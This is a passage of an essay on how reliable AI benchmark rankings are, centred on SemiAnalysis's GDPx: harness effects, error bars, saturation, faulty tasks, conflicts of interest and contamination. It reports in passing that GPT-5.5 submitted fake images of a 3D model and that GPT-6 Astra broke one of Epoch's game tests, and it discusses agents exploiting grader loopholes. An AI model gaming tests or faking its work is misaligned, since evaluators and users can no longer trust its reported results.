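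The harness can matter far more than that. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets the model keep notes, while the other preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, so it can build on what it has already done. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score. A customer whose software works like the second harness may well get that performance, but comparing that score with a rival's score from the standard harness would be unfair.

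The best reasoning setting can also be too slow or expensive for everyday use. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (LeMagIT, 2026) adds that the model is less efficient at medium and low effort. More reasoning doesn't always raise scores. On GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents, Artificial Analysis gave Neon 33.4% on high but 28.0% on xhigh.

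When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's apps usually pass it to an older Opus model. Developers who use the API have to set this up themselves. A test result for Fable 5.2 can therefore include another model's work. The leaderboard of Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks for this reason, which makes OpenAI's comparison with Fable 5.2 less exact. On GDPx, the same flagged task could score zero or be answered by Opus, depending on how SemiAnalysis set up the test.

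Saturated benchmarks can make a weaker model look equal to a stronger one. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench. A much better model could score at most two points higher on that tier of FrontierMath and no higher on ExploitBench.

SemiAnalysis also considers Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, but in Google DeepMind's table, which uses results from Artificial Analysis, five models score between 52.0% and 65.2%. The November models may do better, and faulty tasks may put the real maximum below 100%. Even so, a test isn't saturated in the usual sense if leading models were recently failing a third of its tasks. Artificial Analysis still gives it 10% of the weight in its index.

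### Is Neon overrated?

Neon got a lot of praise on Twitter after its release, and some users called it the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues call it an impressive improvement but overrated. They think most influencers aren't working on problems hard enough to test the limits of frontier models, so their praise mainly reflects how pleasant a model is to work with. They think GDPx correctly ranks the models' abilities in frontier domains.

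Some of the independent results fit this explanation. Neon leads AA-Briefcase on presentation quality with a rating of 1,771, but its overall rating is 1,700, below Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Its reports may therefore look better than they are. Artificial Analysis also measured about 21 minutes per task for Neon and 36 for Carbon, and people tend to enjoy working with a faster model.

But good looks and speed can't explain all of Neon's results. Neon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which doesn't depend on how users feel about a model, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58. Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon cost $6.86 per coding task, Opus 5.5 cost $12.61, and Fable 5.2 cost $15.47. Programmers may therefore prefer Neon because it does the same work for about half the price.

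GDPx is also arguably too narrow and extreme to settle the question, because it covers eleven fields and its tasks are deliberately very hard. Google built Neon for what Kavukcuoglu called "complex, high-frequency workflows". A model can be excellent at everyday work and still fail most GDPx tasks.

Suppose Model A completes 95% of routine tasks and 10% of very hard ones, while Model B completes 90% and 19%. Someone with 50 routine tasks and one very hard one each week would get about 47.6 tasks done with A and 45.2 with B, so they would be right to prefer A, even though B scores almost twice as high on a test of only very hard tasks. If the hard task were worth more than all the others combined, B could easily be the better choice.

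So the users and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because they are judging different work. The evidence supports SemiAnalysis's view that Neon isn't the best model, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on both GDPx and the Artificial Analysis index. But it doesn't show that people like Neon mainly because it's pleasant. To test that, someone could show users unlabeled finished work from several models, ask which they prefer, and have experts check which is correct. If users often preferred Neon's work when it was wrong, SemiAnalysis would have a much stronger case.

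### What agreement between tests can confirm

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come out on top in tests with different tasks and different makers, so their lead probably isn't due to one test-maker's choices. It is fairly safe to say that they were the most capable of these models on difficult work. It is unclear which of the two is better, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, and the two are roughly level in Epoch's results.

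Agreement between Anthropic's launch table and the Artificial Analysis index means less because the index includes versions of four tests in the table: AutomationBench, FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench-Science. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2 on tasks very similar to these, both the table and the index would overstate its ability. GDPx and the Remote Labor Index provide more independent support because they use different tasks.

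Tests can also rank models in the same order while giving badly wrong estimates of their ability. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI judges, the judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its shape.

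An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a job needs to know how well it performs, not just how it ranks against other models. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects and scored 16.4% on GDPx, but neither result measures how often it would succeed at the employer's own tasks.

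## How reliable are the scores and the ranking?

GDPx can separate the strongest models from clearly weaker ones, but it can't reliably rank models only one to three points apart. Luck alone could explain Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon at launch, and perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra's later lead over Claude Fable 5.2. How much faulty tasks lower the scores is a separate question.

### How much could luck change the scores?

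The 206 tasks are a sample of the many similar tasks that SemiAnalysis and its data partners could have written. With another sample, every model would have scored a little differently. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Suppose each task were an independent pass or fail and all tasks counted equally. For a score of $p$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error would then be

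$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{206}} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 percentage points. A model that scores 12.0% could therefore easily have a true score, meaning its average over all tasks of this kind, anywhere from about 7.6% to 16.4%.

Luck affects both models' scores, so the gap between them has a larger standard error than either score alone. For Opus 5.5 and Carbon, the gap's standard error is about 3.1 points, nearly three times the gap itself.

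| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | How often two equally good models would differ this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 3.1 | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 44% |
| Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 5.5 | 3.4 | 10% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2% |
| Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 0.2% |

By this estimate, the launch result is almost no evidence that Opus 5.5 is better than Carbon. The order of the top five models at launch is similarly uncertain. Their scores ranged from 8.5% to 12.0%, a gap of 3.5 points. If five equally good models had a true score of 10% and chance affected each score independently, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average almost 5 points.

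The estimate is rough, and several features of GDPx make the real error smaller:

- Each model attempts each task three times. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the standard error would be only 1.3 points. If a model always got the same result on a given task, the extra attempts would add nothing and the error would stay at 2.3. The truth is somewhere in between.
- Some domains give partial credit. For a given average, marks vary most when they are all either 0 or 1.
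- All models attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores in a comparison, so part of the luck cancels out.

Tasks have unequal weights. In a single-partner domain with eight tasks, one task would be worth 1.1 points, as much as Opus 5.5's lead over Carbon. Tasks from the same partner may also depend on the same skill, in which case 19 such tasks would provide less information than 19 independent ones.

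Because the models attempted the same tasks, the best way to compare two of them is to count only the tasks where their results differ. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra had solved 40 tasks and Fable 5.2 had solved 34, which would roughly match their actual scores if each task were graded pass or fail. If both solved the same 24 tasks, Astra alone solved 16 and Fable alone solved 10. Two equally good models would split those 26 tasks at least this unevenly about 33% of the time. If both had solved the same 30 tasks instead, the split would be 10 to 4, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

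GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore more likely than not the better model on tasks like these, but the evidence is weak. Kan and colleagues are probably right to rank the two leaders above the rest, but they are too confident about their order. By the simple calculation, the benchmark would need about 1,400 tasks for the gap between the two leaders to equal two standard errors, and about 6,700 for the gap between Opus 5.5 and Carbon to do so.

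Kan and colleagues give the launch scores on the website to one decimal place, without error bars. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* calls this omission extremely common, even though rerunning the same model can move some scores by several points. SemiAnalysis could estimate the error from marks it already has. It would draw a random set of tasks from each partner, allowing repeats, recalculate every model's score, and do this thousands of times. If Opus 5.5 came out ahead of Carbon in only 60% of the draws, readers would know to treat the two as tied.

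### Were the test conditions fair?

Error bars would reflect chance variation but not differences in how SemiAnalysis ran the models, and adding tasks wouldn't remove any error from those differences. Observers complained at launch that the conditions weren't the same for all the models. The Decoder described an Epoch AI study in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on a question-and-answer test, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, changing only the harness moved scores by up to 11 points.

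Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies often publish results for coding agents with very little information about the harness, prompts or sampling. Marie thinks the reality is more complicated than the results published in early September suggested. In those results, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appeared to be better than GPT-6 at coding, and Fable 5.1 appeared to be far behind.

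Technical failures can also lower a score. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* mentions errors and rate limits at a model's provider, and an agent that works for hours is more likely to run into them than a model that answers one question. The tester has to notice such failures and repeat the affected attempts.

No set of conditions is neutral, though. A common harness makes the models themselves easier to compare, while each company's own harness is closer to what customers use. Either choice is defensible if the leaderboard lists the harness, the reasoning setting and the limits next to each score.

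The choice of domains also affects the ranking. GPT-6 Astra takes first place when SemiAnalysis leaves out three of them. Other rankings are just as sensitive. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place in October but lost that place about a week later, when Artificial Analysis updated the index (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*).

### Choosing tasks that models fail

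Choosing tasks that certain models fail puts those models at a disadvantage. Kan and colleagues describe a target success rate below 20% and name GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 as examples of the models to beat, so SemiAnalysis probably used these two to judge difficulty. Google announced Carbon five days before GDPx came out, so SemiAnalysis can hardly have used it to choose many tasks. The bias would therefore have helped Carbon against Opus 5.5.

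The size of the bias depends partly on whether SemiAnalysis made new attempts after choosing the tasks. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 draft tasks. The test-maker tries it three times on each and keeps the 34 or so tasks it never solves. If those same attempts count as the official result, the model scores zero. With three new attempts per task, it scores about 30%, because its earlier failures on those tasks were only bad luck. New attempts don't remove the bias that comes from keeping tasks the model really is bad at.

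Any bias doesn't seem to have hurt the two models much compared with their main rivals. In October, Epoch AI's index of capabilities scored both at 169, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol (168), Fable 5.1 (166) and Gemini 4 Argon (166) (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GDPx also ranks both above the other three, and a strong bias against them would probably have changed that.

Choosing hard tasks affects the level of the scores much more. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that benchmarks are often calibrated to measure progress over earlier AI, not performance relative to people. They chose 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, whether or not models usually fail them, and graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but scored only 8.5% and 9.6% on GDPx. The comparison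 is loose because the work and the grading differ.

### Hard tasks or broken ones?

Good evidence supports SemiAnalysis's claim that many popular benchmarks include unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) used human reviewers and human-supervised AI agents to examine SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test for coding agents, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI had already retired SWE-bench Verified in February, a year and a half after releasing it.

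The problem also affects benchmarks outside programming. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 benchmarks and found that almost all had weaknesses that undermine the claims based on them. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Both reviews came out before GDPx.

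A benchmark made of very hard tasks is especially vulnerable to faulty ones, because selecting for difficulty also selects for faults. Suppose specialists draft 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible because of a mistake and 150 of the rest are hard enough for the benchmark. Every model fails the 50 faulty tasks, so they are selected too. The benchmark then has 200 tasks, 25% of them faulty, compared with 5% of the drafts. If a later check catches 40 of the faulty tasks, 10 remain among 160, or about 6%.

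GDPx relies mainly on specialists to write sound tasks and on SemiAnalysis to revise and check them. This should catch many faults, but SWE-Bench Pro shows that a well-known benchmark can still contain many faulty tasks. If 30% of GDPx's tasks were impossible, spread evenly across the domains, Opus 5.5's score of 12.0% would be about 17% on the remaining tasks. Every other score would rise by the same proportion, so the ranking wouldn't change.

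Faults that let wrong answers pass can distort the ranking more than impossible tasks do, because an impossible task affects all models equally, while a loophole helps only the models that use it. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes a programming benchmark by olympiad medallists whose public tests accept some incorrect solutions. Agents can also find loopholes themselves. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's board game tests. On GDPx, exploiting loopholes in three average tasks would add about 1.5 points, more than the gap between first and second place at launch.

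Researchers at Stanford developed a way to find faulty questions from the pattern of models' answers. For instance, a question is suspicious if weak models tend to get it right and strong ones get it wrong. A language model screens the flagged questions before experts review them. Across nine well-known benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions ranked most suspicious were flawed. SemiAnalysis could apply the method to most of GDPx, but it would hardly work with binary grading in finance and law, where nearly every model fails every task, so there is no pattern to analyse.

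The most convincing check is to have a specialist who didn't write the task attempt it. In Epoch AI's test with the video game Slay the Spire, the best model won 20% of its runs on the hardest setting, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The comparison shows that the game is winnable and that the models are far behind top players. GDPx's leaderboard has no human entry, so readers can't interpret its 12% the same way.

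At 20 hours per task and $150 an hour, specialists would cost about $618,000 for all 206 tasks, but only $90,000 for a random sample of 30. If none of the 30 were faulty, then very probably less than 10% of the whole benchmark would be. Employers would also learn much more from the specialists' own success rate than from another model's score.

### Conflicts of interest

Kan and colleagues credit improvements in specialised benchmarks to startups that build practice tasks for training AI models. These startups have the expertise GDPx needs, but their natural customers are AI companies, so a data partner could be selling training tasks to a company whose models it helps to test.

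Training on tasks from the same partner could raise a model's score even if no test tasks leaked. Suppose an AI company buys hundreds of practice tasks from the only partner in a domain, and its model learns what that partner's tasks and graders usually require. If this raised the model's score in that domain by 20 points, its GDPx score would rise by 1.8. Some of the gain could be real skill, and some might disappear on tasks from another author.

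A partner may also benefit from low scores, because AI companies have little reason to buy practice tasks that their models already solve. A domain in which every model fails is therefore good advertising for the partner that wrote it. The partner still has a reason to avoid broken tasks, because finding them would annoy its customers.

GDPx's list of partners gives each company's domain but not its customers. SemiAnalysis could ask partners to disclose which AI companies have bought similar tasks from them. It could also leave out one partner at a time and check whether the ranking changes. Readers can already use the domain scores to do this for the nine domains with a single partner. Opus 5.5 led Carbon by 1.1 points at launch, so leaving out one domain in which it led by more than about 12 points would have put Carbon first.

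SemiAnalysis has commercial interests, since it sells research on the industry it ranks. It says that AI labs and cloud companies use data from InferenceX, its AI chip benchmark. The firm could lose customers over an unwelcome ranking or attract subscribers with a surprising one. Fernandez-Llorca (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies, found misaligned incentives and attempts to game results across the field, so GDPx is not unusual in this respect.

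SemiAnalysis ranked one of Google's Gemini models second after predicting the demise of Gemini, which is some evidence against favouritism. Another risk is that people look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Kan and colleagues were pleased that the ranking without three domains matched their own impression of the models. If it hadn't, they might have examined more rollouts and found more errors. Deciding on the checks before seeing the scores would reduce this risk.

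### How much can outsiders check?

SemiAnalysis calls InferenceX "independent, vendor neutral, reproducible". To reproduce a GDPx score, an outsider would need the tasks, their files, the graders and the harness. Publishing them would make faults easier to find but would also let the tasks and solutions get into future models' training data.

Even a small leak of solutions into training data could change the ranking. A new model that solved ten average tasks only because it had seen their solutions in training would gain about 5 points, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists such contamination and wrong reference answers among the long-known problems that led to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified.

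Both of SemiAnalysis's articles about GDPx are partly paywalled, but the leaderboard is free and the website publishes some rollouts. A complete rollout helps outsiders spot unfair tasks, but it also reveals much of the task. Failed rollouts are safer to publish than successful ones, which contain a working solution, and they are more useful for finding unfair tasks.

As a compromise for another benchmark, SemiAnalysis's *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* offers records of coding sessions that omit the prompts, code and tool contents but keep the timing and length of each request. These records are detailed enough for testing chips. Similar records for GDPx might show that an attempt stopped early, but nobody could use them to judge whether a legal task had a defensible answer.

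GDPval published a sixth of its tasks, with prompts and reference files, and kept the rest private. If SemiAnalysis published the same share of GDPx, about 34 tasks, specialists could inspect them, and SemiAnalysis could later compare scores on the public and private tasks. If a new model improved on earlier models much more on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination would be the likely reason.

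Ganhotra proposes a broader rule that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset if there is one. GDPx's alternative leaderboard provides a second score, but SemiAnalysis chose that leaderboard's domains to avoid safety classifiers, not to remove doubtful tasks.

An outside reviewer such as Epoch AI could examine the private tasks in confidence and publish only its findings, which would avoid most of the risk of a leak. SemiAnalysis could also release all the original tasks once version 2 replaces them, when making them public would do little harm. Specialists could then check how many of the tasks that models failed were fair.
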